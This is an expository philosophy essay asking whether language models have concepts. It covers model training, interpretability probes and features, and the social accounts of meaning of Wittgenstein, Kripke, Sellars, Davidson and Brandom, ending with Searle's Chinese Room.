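# Can language models have concepts? Social judgement, human feedback and shared environments

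## Concepts, judgements and the training of language models

A concept is an ability to think of a thing, a kind or a property. Someone who has the concept of a rash can use it in many different thoughts (that this is a rash, that rashes itch, that the cream did nothing for the rash) and can apply it correctly or incorrectly. Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over whether these programs have concepts or only a command of the words people use to express them.

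The question is difficult partly because philosophers also disagree about what concepts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), some identify them with mental representations (word-like items inside the thinker), others with abilities, and others with abstract objects (roughly, meanings that different thinkers can grasp). The definition above refers to an ability but doesn't rule out representations. Critics of the ability view object that the abilities themselves need explaining, and that mental representations may well be the best explanation.

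Suppose a user types "I have a red rash on my calf" to a medical chatbot. The chatbot asks how long the rash has been there, whether it itches and whether a tick has bitten the user lately, and it recommends seeing a doctor if the rash spreads. A nurse on a telephone line might reply in much the same way. Does the chatbot have the concept of a rash? If replying sensibly is not enough, what more would it need?

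Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that what lies behind a model's replies matters even when the replies are sensible. They imagine a doctor who has consulted a model about a puzzling case and must decide how far to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95% on a diagnostic test does not settle the matter, because a model can reach that score through shortcuts that may not work for an unusual case like this one. She needs to know whether the model grasps how causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is only skilled with medical phrases. Queloz and Beckmann are writing about understanding, which takes more than having a concept. A patient who knows almost nothing about skin disease can still wonder whether she has a rash. But nobody can understand rashes without being able to think about them, so the doctor's question is partly about whether the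 model has the relevant concepts.

### Four abilities behind one reply

Several abilities could play a part in the chatbot's reply, and a system might have some without the others.

Using a word such as "rash" fluently means putting it where a competent speaker would and responding to other people's uses in the expected way. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a huge table of possible exchanges. Blockhead would use "rash" fluently, but few people would say it had any concepts. Actual language models work differently. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models memorise some of their training text but also produce sequences that the text does not contain. Still, if Block's intuition about the machine is right, using a word fluently is not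 enough to show that a model has the concept.

Discriminating instances is a different skill, which involves responding one way to rashes and another way to everything else. A smoke alarm discriminates smoke from clean air without using words, and an app that sorts photographs of skin into "rash" and "no rash" does something similar. A chatbot that takes in only text can discriminate only between descriptions, such as a report of raised, itchy patches and a report of a bruise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the ability view with the concept of a cat, which might amount to the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The inferences matter because a smoke alarm can discriminate smoke without inferring anything from it.

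To represent a rash, a system needs an internal state that is about rashes. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions: the state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. Many theorists therefore appeal to the state's function. Evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs to catch flies, so a response to a bee counts as an error. In a language model, training might play the role of evolution. The chatbot would then represent rashes only if it had a state whose function was to register them, and that state would be in error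 if a smear of red ink set it off.

Judging is taking something to be so, in this case taking the mark on the user's calf to be a rash. Someone who asks "Could it be a rash?" or says "It isn't a rash" represents a rash without judging that there is one. A judgement commits the thinker to something that the facts can refute. If the red patch comes from a marker pen, the judgement was false and the thinker ought to drop it. Judgements must also have parts that can be recombined, so anyone who can think that the calf is red and the ankle swollen can also think that the ankle is red and the calf swollen. This is roughly what the philosopher Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint. A sceptic about chatbots may grant that they write fluently, tell things apart and even represent them, but deny that they ever commit themselves to anything.

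Three terms help describe how two thinkers can share the concept of a rash and still differ a good deal. The content of a word, thought or internal state is what it is about. The content of "rash" in the user's message is a condition of the skin, not the word "rash" or the sentences that contain it. A conception is the body of information that a thinker associates with a concept. A dermatologist's conception of rashes includes dozens of causes and their treatments, while her patient's may include little more than redness and itching, but they are thinking about the same condition and can discuss it. Cognitive significance concerns whether two thoughts seem to the thinker to be about the same thing. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, but a reader who doesn't know the name Blair learns something from "George Orwell is Eric Blair" and nothing from "George Orwell is George Orwell".

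Concepts and conceptions are easy to confuse. Someone who objects that a chatbot cannot think about rashes because it has never itched has pointed to a gap in its conception of rashes. A gap this large may also keep the chatbot's words from having the same content as ours, but showing that would take a further argument.

Having concepts is also different from being conscious, that is, having subjective experience. The four abilities are described without reference to feeling. Millière and Buckner treat the two questions separately. They report that philosophers and cognitive scientists are moving towards agreement that current models are unlikely to be conscious, but still dispute whether the models' internal states represent the world. The questions may overlap, since some philosophers hold that nobody can have certain concepts, such as that of pain, without having had the experience. If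 they are right, an unconscious chatbot lacks those concepts, but it would not follow that it lacks the concept of a rash.

### From predicting text to answering and acting

Training a language model begins with splitting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The word "bank" starts out with the same vector wherever it occurs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that if "water", "mud" and "fish" have come earlier, the later layers shift this vector towards the meaning "side of a river".

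After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to texts people wrote. For example, if the model gives "rash" a probability of 0.1 at the end of the sentence "The child had a red, itchy rash", the penalty is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.5. The calculation uses only the probability the model gave to the token that came next,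 not any observation of a child or their skin.

Many sceptical arguments start from that fact. It deserves weight, but it describes how training scores a model and leaves open what has to happen inside the model for it to score well. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that because developers first trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does and it therefore cannot reason.

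This training produces a base model, which has no particular tendency to answer the text it is given. If the text is "I have a red rash on my calf", the model may well continue with "and it's been there since Tuesday, has anyone else had this?", because people who write such sentences on forums tend to continue that way.

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has trained on, makes clear. Human preferences usually enter after that, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the recipe that Srivastava and Aggarwal outline, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training moves the chatbot towards answers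 that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For sums and code, they can also use a program to check whether the answer is right. All this training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a removable filter on top of a neutral core.

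An agent is a chatbot with tools. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands to search a file, query a database or run code, and adds the results to the model's next input. In the rash case, an agent with access to the user's medical record might find that the user began a new antibiotic last week, and ask about allergies. Lin notes that the whole system can work as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction.

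The boundaries are less sharp in practice than these labels suggest. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers have documented its training in detail. Their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), covers three stages of base training, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the family's environmental impact, a shared base branches into one version for following instructions and another for reasoning. But that base has already been fine-tuned on reasoning examples, so it is not a base model in the strict sense of one trained only to predict general text.

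The differences between base models, chatbots and agents still determine which systems an argument applies to. According to one argument, a system's internal states are about whatever it needs to keep track of to do its job, and a language model's job concerns only words. This has some force against a base model; Millière and Buckner grant that next-token prediction looks ill suited to giving internal states the function of carrying information about the world. The argument is much less clearly effective against a chatbot, since the people whose preferences shaped it may have favoured some answers because they were right about rashes. Another objection, that a model never sees the results of what it does, is true of a base model during its training on text but not of an agent reading the output of its own search. Evidence in favour of concepts needs the same care. If the agent finds the antibiotic,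 its success is partly due to the search tool, and so is weak evidence about the base model underneath. GPT-3, which set off much of the philosophical discussion in 2020, was a base model, whereas Lin observes that most of the models in today's products have had further training.

### Looking inside with probes and features

Different abilities could produce the same reply, so researchers also examine what happens inside the model. They can record every number in every layer, whereas nobody can record a brain this completely, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

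A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from this internal activity. To build one for rashes, a researcher might run a model on a thousand messages, half of them describing a rash, and save the vectors from one layer. She would then train the classifier to tell the two halves apart and test it on new messages. If it does well, the layer contains information that separates the two kinds of message, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers alter the activity and see how the model's behavior changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got worse at making its verbs agree. They also describe some probes that seemed to distinguish true statements from false ones but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. These probes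 had probably picked up something that merely went along with truth. A probe for rashes might likewise have learned to detect whether a patient was worried.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with a recognisable topic. A layer's vector can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the further that point lies along a topic's direction, the more strongly the model is registering the topic. The best-known example comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 described a Golden Gate Bridge feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz use it to show how much a feature must do before it is comparable to a concept. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which is evidence that it was not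 a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for and supplies labelled examples. The bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers then name each direction based on the texts that activate it most. They need this method because models seem to pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so single neurons rarely represent one specific thing. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method's reliability is disputed, since it can split one topic across several directions or turn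 up statistical artefacts. In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann add that a model may hold what people would treat as a single concept in several partly overlapping forms. A researcher who found a rash feature therefore could not assume that it was the model's whole concept of a rash.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how far a model's answers can diverge from its internal activity. Laubrock compared six base models with their further-trained versions. In one task, the models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Further training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34, where d′ measures how well a judge tells two classes apart regardless of any bias towards one answer. Those texts are not public, so Laubrock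 added a task that others can repeat, deciding whether statements with and without negation are true. Probes could detect the truth at or near the maximum score in every model. Several base models made no use of this information in their answers, but in this task further training helped and corrected the problem.

So we cannot infer a model's answers directly from what a probe finds, or a chatbot's answers directly from a base model's. It is harder to say whether the repaired answers are judgements. The model now labels true statements "true", and some of its internal activity correlates with their truth. A sceptic will reply that this is still only an answer, and that no probe can show that a model *takes* a statement to be true until someone has explained what doing so would involve.

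## Shared judgement as a condition for concepts, 1953 to 1994

Someone who judges that a mark is a rash can be wrong, so there must be a standard for the judgement other than whatever that person is inclined to say. Between 1953 and 1994, Ludwig Wittgenstein, Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom each explained the source of that standard partly in terms of other people. They wrote mostly about language, but their arguments bear on concepts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the best-known sceptical arguments about meaning rely on features of content itself. If they work at all, they work for anything that has content, whether a word or a thought.

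### Wittgenstein on going on in the same way

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both orders, which raises the question of what makes 1002 the correct next number.

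One answer is that the teacher meant 1002. But she didn't think of that step when she gave the order, and she didn't think of writing 1868 after 1866 either. She can say that if anyone had asked her, she would have answered "1002", and Wittgenstein does not doubt it. He doubts that her meaning the order had somehow taken all the steps in advance. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any finite run of uses fits more than one rule.
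2. An explanation of the rule is a further string of words or examples, which a pupil can also take in more than one way.
3. If people could grasp a rule only by interpreting it, every use would accord with the rule on one interpretation and conflict with it on another, so no use would be correct or incorrect.
4. People do obey rules and break them. There must therefore be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and it shows in what they do.
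5. Obeying a rule is a practice. Thinking that one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, so nobody can obey a rule privately.

Simple mathematics shows that many rules fit the same examples. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n, but it also fits 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives 34 as the fifth number. The claim about explanations is also hard to deny, because a teacher trying to exclude odd readings can only offer more words and more examples.

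Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost. A walker's training in reacting to signposts explains only what causes her to turn left. He adds that she counts as going by the sign only if there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. Being convinced that one is following a rule does not make it true. Wittgenstein imagines a man with this conviction who traces a line with one leg of a pair of compasses while the other leg draws a second line. The man keeps changing the opening, watching the first line intently as if it were guiding him, but nobody can find any regularity in what he does.

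All this supports the claim that a rule needs repeated, regular use more than the claim that it needs several people. Wittgenstein denies that there could have been only one occasion on which only one person obeyed a rule, but that leaves open whether one person could obey a rule many times. He later imagines people who talk only to themselves, and an explorer who translates what they say.

Wittgenstein remarks that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. He illustrates this with measurement. If everyone accepted the same definition of a metre but got wildly different lengths whenever they measured the same table, they would have no practice of measuring. Similarly, two nurses might both define a rash as "an area of irritated or inflamed skin". If they almost never agreed about which patients had one, the definition would not help either of them understand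 the other's reports.

Wittgenstein considers the objection that this lets a majority decide what is true. He answers that the agreement is in "form of life", not in opinions. People share ways of reacting and acting that make disputes possible. For example, all the staff of a clinic can mistake a marker-pen stain for a rash, and they can discover the mistake because they mostly agree about what is red, what itches and what comes off with soap.

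### Kripke's community and its limits

Saul Kripke made the community's part much larger in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), although, as Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, he neither endorsed the views in it nor claimed that they were certainly Wittgenstein's. His central example concerns someone who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "+" she has always meant plus and never quus, where

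x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

For 12 and 30 both functions give 42, and for 56 and 56 both give 112. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. But for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. The sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, and how that fact justifies her answering "125". The same puzzle arises for ordinary words. Perhaps by "table" she has always meant "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is.

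The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out three objections to an obvious candidate, her disposition to answer "125". First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in. They therefore fit both addition and a function that matches addition for every sum she could manage but gives 5 for the rest. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. If a pupil regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, we want to say that he means plus and adds badly, but someone who reads his meaning off his answers must say that he means another function. Third, a disposition concerns what a person will say, whereas meaning plus bears on what she ought to say.

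Blackburn (1984) argues in *The Individual Strikes Back* that the objection from finite dispositions fails. A glass is brittle even if it would decay long before anyone could carry it to Alpha Centauri and hit it with a rock there. In the same way, the answer a person would accept for an enormous sum may be the one she would reach by repeating steps she is disposed to take, though she would die before she finished. Blackburn still agrees with Kripke that dispositions alone do not explain why she ought to give that answer. Another reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, which no other fact explains. Kripke called that reply desperate, because a state of a finite mind would have to settle the right answer in endlessly many cases, and nobody had explained how it could.

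Kripke, in a proposal he drew from Wittgenstein, concedes that no such fact exists. On this proposal, people are justified in saying that Jones means plus when his answers agree with theirs often enough. If a customer hands over a slip marked "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five red apples, each can say that the other means five by "five". Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island since birth, has nobody to agree or disagree with, so whatever seems right to him is right.

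Wright (1984) points out that Kripke's interpretation requires a community to be better off than a private speaker, since the case against the private speaker is not supposed to extend to everybody at once. Blackburn replies that it does extend. Suppose that nobody ever adds a number of more than a trillion digits. Then all the sums people ever do fit addition, but they also fit a function that gives 5 for any longer number. So if finite use leaves open what Crusoe means, it also leaves open what we mean. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, the same is true of the community.

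*How Private Must an Objectionably Private Language Be?* defends Kripke by arguing that Blackburn misunderstands what it is to go on in the "same" way. A simpler reply is that agreement, on Kripke's account, does not fix what anyone means, so the account is not undermined if agreement is too finite to do so. Agreement only gives people grounds for saying that Jones means plus. But this reply makes the account more vulnerable to the case of Crusoe. A visitor who watched him count coconuts for a month would also have grounds for saying that he meant five by some noise, and Crusoe could check his own use against marks he had made earlier. G. P. Baker and Peter Hacker argued along these lines in 1984 that a practice requires acting on many occasions but does not require many agents.

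Some contributors to Verheggen's fortieth-anniversary volume look for answers that do not rely on a community. James Shaw argues that a person means plus because addition is the most regular continuation of the sums she has done. Hannah Ginsborg argues that someone can know that "125" is the right way to go on from her earlier answers without first knowing what she meant by them. Critics dispute these answers too, and in the same volume Alexander Miller argues that Ginsborg's fails. The requirement that has survived best is that a use's seeming right must differ from its being right. Other people are one source of that difference, but it is much less certain that they are the only one.

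### Sellars on justification and three kinds of move

Sellars came to the subject from knowledge. A thermometer responds reliably to the temperature but doesn't know how warm the room is. What is missing? In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) he argued that when we credit someone with knowledge, we are not describing something that happens inside her. We are placing her in what he called the logical space of reasons, among those who can justify what they say. For simple reports of what one sees, the argument has these steps:

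1. A reliable response to green things is not yet knowledge that something is green.
2. The report "This is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker also understands that her saying it, in the right conditions, is a good reason to believe that something green is there.
3. To understand this, she needs to know what the right conditions are, and therefore needs many other concepts.
4. People acquire these concepts together, by learning a language in which others already give reasons and ask for them.

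Sellars told a story about a tie salesman called John, who has only seen colours in daylight. After someone installs electric lighting in the shop, John describes a tie as green. A neighbour takes him outside, and he sees that it is blue. John learns to say indoors that the tie looks green, and later to work out that it must be blue. His eyes worked well before the lesson, but afterwards he also knows when to trust them and could explain this to a customer.

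In other work from the same decade, Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game and distinguished three kinds of move. A speaker moves from perception into language when she sees a red, bumpy patch and says "That's a rash". She moves within language when she infers from this claim that she may be allergic to her new cream. She moves from language into action when she says "I'll stop using it" and puts the tube away. Only the second move is an inference. Seeing the patch causes her report but is not a claim she infers it from, and putting the tube away is an action, not a further claim.

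The claim that a thermometer lacks knowledge is easy to accept, but Sellars's demand that a speaker understand her own reliability is more doubtful. A two-year-old who says "doggie" when a dog walks in seems to know that there is a dog in the room, though she could not say why anyone should believe her. Sellars could treat early words as steps towards knowledge, which adults help to complete by correcting the child, but then children would begin to know things later than most parents think they do.

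His argument is also about knowledge, but a person can have a concept without knowing whether it applies, as when she wonders whether she has a rash. To draw a conclusion about concepts, Sellars needs a further claim about what makes a word descriptive. In a 1958 essay, which Brandom (2018) quotes in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, he claimed that words describe things, rather than only label them, because they place those things "in a space of implications". Brandom gives the example of an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. Someone clearing the attic can sort the boxes by colour, but the colours describe the boxes only once she learns that the owner wants the red ones thrown out, the green ones kept and the yellow ones looked through.

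If concepts depend on their implications, it doesn't follow that they also depend on other people. Crusoe, alone on his island, could see a berry, infer from its colour that it was ripe and eat it. Sellars mainly treated other people as those who teach us to use and defend our words, which is a claim about how we acquire concepts. Whether it is also a claim about what concepts are depends on whether someone could have them without being taught.

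### Davidson's triangle

Davidson made the second person part of what gives thoughts their content. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds two arguments in his papers, one about the objects of our thoughts and another about the idea of error. Combined and shortened, they go as follows:

1. What a simple thought such as "There's a cow" is about depends on what has typically caused thoughts of that kind.
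2. Many things along the same chain have typically caused them: the cow, the light on its way to the eye, the stimulation of the retina and even events that took place before there were cows.
3. Nothing about a single creature's responses picks out one of these causes as the object of its thought.
4. If a second creature responds to the same thing, and the two respond to each other, their responses help to pick it out. It is the cause at which the lines from the two creatures meet.
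5. Each creature comes to expect the thing when it sees the other react. Sometimes this expectation fails, and that makes room for the idea of error.
6. To have a belief, a creature must have the idea that a belief can be false. Only communication provides this idea, so only creatures that have communicated have beliefs.

The name "triangulation" comes from surveying. If two people stand 10 metres apart and each sees a tree at 45 degrees to the line between them, the tree is 5 metres from that line. One person who could not move would know only the tree's direction. Davidson imagined himself bolted to the earth. He might deal successfully with objects, but the question of where they were would have no meaning for him. He thought that a creature without anyone to talk to would likewise be unable to make sense of how things are apart from how they seem.

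Ludwig objects that two creatures share too many causes for the triangle to single one out. When two people watching television both gasp, the picture on the screen has caused both gasps, but so have the signal, the events in the studio and whatever led up to them. Similarly, adding a second observer of a cow doesn't exclude the cow's ancestors, because the causal lines traced back from the two observers meet at the cow and then continue together to those ancestors.

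In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge drew on the science of vision to deny that a second creature was necessary. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, the height of her image on your retina halves, but she doesn't seem to shrink. Your visual system takes distance into account, so its states track her height rather than the size of the image. Other animals' visual systems do comparable things, and the animals don't need a companion for this. On Burge's view, such states are already about things in the world.

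Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends Davidson but gives up this part of his argument. She separates the distance problem from the aspect problem. The distance problem is whether a creature is responding to the cow or to its own retina. The aspect problem is whether it is responding to the cow as a cow, as an animal, as something brown or as part of the landscape. Davidson thought that animals without language could solve the distance problem together. When two lionesses hunt a gazelle, they watch it and each other, so an observer can say that both are responding to the gazelle, though neither has the concept of one. Verheggen thinks that an animal on its own can respond to distant things just as well, and that only people who talk to each other can solve the aspect problem.

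Her reason is that any two things are alike in countless respects. Someone has to pick which respect matters for a word, and be able to tell things that are alike in that respect from things that only seem to be. A solitary person could draw this line wherever she liked. Two speakers can disagree about whether an animal in the mist is a cow, and then settle the question. Together they fix what it takes for "cow" to apply, but they don't decide whether this animal meets the condition. Unlike Kripke's community, they need not use the same words in the same way, as long as each understands what the other means.

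One person can arguably disagree with herself. Ludwig describes someone who sees a man on a hillside, walks closer and two minutes later sees a small withered tree. Since men do not turn into trees, she has to give up one of her beliefs, and what she sees on the hillside gives her grounds for deciding which. Verheggen asks how anyone could get the idea of objectivity from her own point of view alone. But a child also hears her teacher from her own point of view. If the teacher's "no" can show the child that she was wrong, it is not obvious why a closer look could not do the same.

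The argument also seems to imply that animals and infants have no beliefs. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We would naturally explain the barking by saying that the dog thinks the cat is up there. Davidson answered that a dog's behaviour lacks the dense connections that link our concepts of cats and trees to other concepts. Ludwig takes this to show only that our words are too precise for the dog's thoughts. There may be several equally good ways to describe what a dog believes, just as we can describe the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

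A further difficulty is how an infant could take part in her first conversation if she can have concepts only after communicating in language. Verheggen accepts that the account is circular. She thinks it is hopeless to try to build meaning out of materials that have none, since anything in the mind or the world can still be taken in different ways. The account is non-reductive: it gives necessary but not sufficient conditions, describing what must be true of people who already mean things by their words. On Verheggen's reading, Davidson cannot be faulted for failing to explain how meaning begins, because nobody can explain it in detail. But this also means that someone who doubts whether a creature has any concepts cannot settle the matter by observing that it and another creature respond to the same things, because she would first have to know whether their exchange was linguistic.

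### Davidson on Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Davidson objected in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test" that this shows the interrogator too little of the machine's behaviour, whereas many other critics have objected that the test examines only outward behaviour. The interrogator sees the machine's words but not what prompts them, so she cannot work out what they are about, or whether the machine means anything by them.

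Davidson wanted her to see the machine among other objects and observe how its words and actions varied with what happened around it. He thought a machine needed the right connections to things and people, and that those connections had to have a history, but he did not think the machine's material disqualified it. According to a later essay that Verheggen quotes, a speaker must have a history that leads back "directly or indirectly" to triangulation. The word "indirectly" is important here, since a system that learns from text learns from people who have triangulated.

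The demand for a history is questionable even for human beings. Ludwig observes that we find out what concepts someone has by looking at what she can do with them, not at how she acquired them. If he is right, a machine with the right abilities would not lack concepts just because it lacked the right history, though the interrogator's view of its surroundings might still be valuable evidence of what its words are about.

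### Brandom's parrot and the keeping of score

Brandom developed Sellars's idea of a space of implications in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and summarised the result in his 2018 lectures. One of his examples is a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". The owner discovers that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones and dogs are not. She might apply the word without ever making a mistake, yet she has no idea what she has found out about a cat when the light comes on. A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things is in the same position. It does not know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over cannot also be green all over. Brandom's argument is this:

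1. Responding differently to different things is common to everything in nature. Iron sorts its surroundings by rusting in some of them.
2. A response describes something, and so applies a concept, only if further claims or actions follow from it.
3. To grasp what follows from a claim is to know what someone who makes it is committed to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out.
4. Speakers have these commitments and entitlements in a practice where they keep track of one another's.

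Suppose Ana looks at her son's arm and tells Ben, "Leo has a rash." She is now committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that something is wrong with Leo's skin, whether or not she has thought of it. Ben regards her as entitled to the claim because she is looking at the arm in good light. Her word entitles him to make the claim too, so if he rings the nursery and they ask how he knows, he can refer them to Ana. Ben then points out that the mark has come off on a towel and asks whether Leo was painting that morning. A rash would not come off on a towel, so Ana must either contest what Ben has said or withdraw her claim. She withdraws it and accepts that the mark is paint.

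Brandom calls what Ben does scorekeeping. Throughout the conversation, Ben keeps track of what Ana is committed to and which of those commitments she is entitled to, and she does the same for him. Their scores can differ. Before Ben mentioned the towel, Ana still thought she was entitled to her claim, but Ben had noticed her error and counted her as committed to the claim but no longer entitled to it.

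The example shows why Brandom doesn't count the parrot as a speaker. If it squawks "That's red", we can infer that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor, because its squawks are correlated with red things. We can make the same kind of inference when a person reports that the traffic light is red, but her report is also testimony, so we can use what she said as a premise in our own reasoning and ask her to justify it. She can also use the same words, and the concept of red, without claiming that the light is red, as in "If the light is red, we'll be late".

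Nobody knows everything that follows from having a rash, and a dermatologist will draw many inferences that her patient cannot. If every inference counted towards having the concept, the two of them would have different concepts and could not disagree about the same rash. If only some count, Brandom needs to say which. Scorekeeping helps explain how the two communicate, because the dermatologist can work out what the patient's claim commits him to even when he can't. It is less helpful in explaining the least a person must know to have the concept at all.

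Brandom sees little point in arguing over whether the word "concept" applies to animals and infants. He is willing to let others use it for mere labels, provided they do not then credit anyone who uses labels with the abilities that describing requires. Malcolm's dog may therefore have concepts in a weak sense. It may even draw practical conclusions, since it runs to the tree, but it does not assure Malcolm that the cat is up there.

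The doubts about Kripke's community arise again, in a new form, with Brandom's scorekeepers. Brandom denies that being committed is only a matter of others treating someone as committed, which would mean that the scorekeepers together could never be wrong. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker takes to follow from her claim from what really follows, and no score is final, even one that everyone shares. But a lone thinker might make the same distinction about herself. Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* that a human being can give himself orders, obey them and blame himself, and it is not clear why he could not also hold himself to an earlier claim. He could not, alone, vouch for something to another person or take something on another's word. Judging needs other people by definition if it includes being able to do that, but the need is unproved if judging requires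 only that one's claims be open to correction.

The four accounts therefore set different requirements, and a thinker could meet one of them without meeting the others.

| Account | What the thinker must do | What other people contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein | Use words in a regular practice, in which thinking a use correct does not make it correct | Enough agreement in judgements for communication; on Kripke's reading, the only check on what seems right | One person may be able to sustain a practice, and a community's agreement is also finite |
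| Sellars | Report what she perceives, draw inferences, act on them and justify her reports | They teach her the language and ask her for reasons | Small children seem to know things before they can justify them |
| Davidson | Share a world with another speaker and recognise that beliefs can be false | Their responses help to fix what hers are about and reveal errors | Perception seems to reach distant things without help, and a second look can also reveal an error |
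| Brandom | Grasp what follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out, and answer for it | They keep track of her commitments and entitlements and challenge her claims | It is unclear how many consequences she must grasp, or why she could not keep her own score |

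## The objection that text has no contact with the world, from 1980

Davidson complained that the interrogator in Turing's test sees a machine's words but not what prompts them. Since 1980, other philosophers have argued that if a machine deals only in words, or in symbols of any kind, its words are not about anything. Their versions of this objection differ on what the machine is missing and what would supply it.

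### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's target was a group of programs that answered questions about stories. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story left this unsaid. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. To refute them, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a program's work himself in Chinese, a language he didn't know. In the version he wrote for Scientific American (1990), he sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies the symbols only by their shapes. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules and hands other symbols back. He has no idea that they are asking questions, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument is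 short:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, whether a man or a computer runs it.

According to the systems reply, the man is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. Then "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*), so if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either. This doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. For example, the man's visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in his two eyes, even if he knows no geometry. But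 Searle can still ask what reason anyone has, apart from the good answers, to believe that a memorised rule book understands Chinese.

According to another answer, the robot reply, the symbols would have meaning if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man would handle them without knowing where they came from. In his view, contact with the world therefore makes no difference if it reaches the program as symbols.

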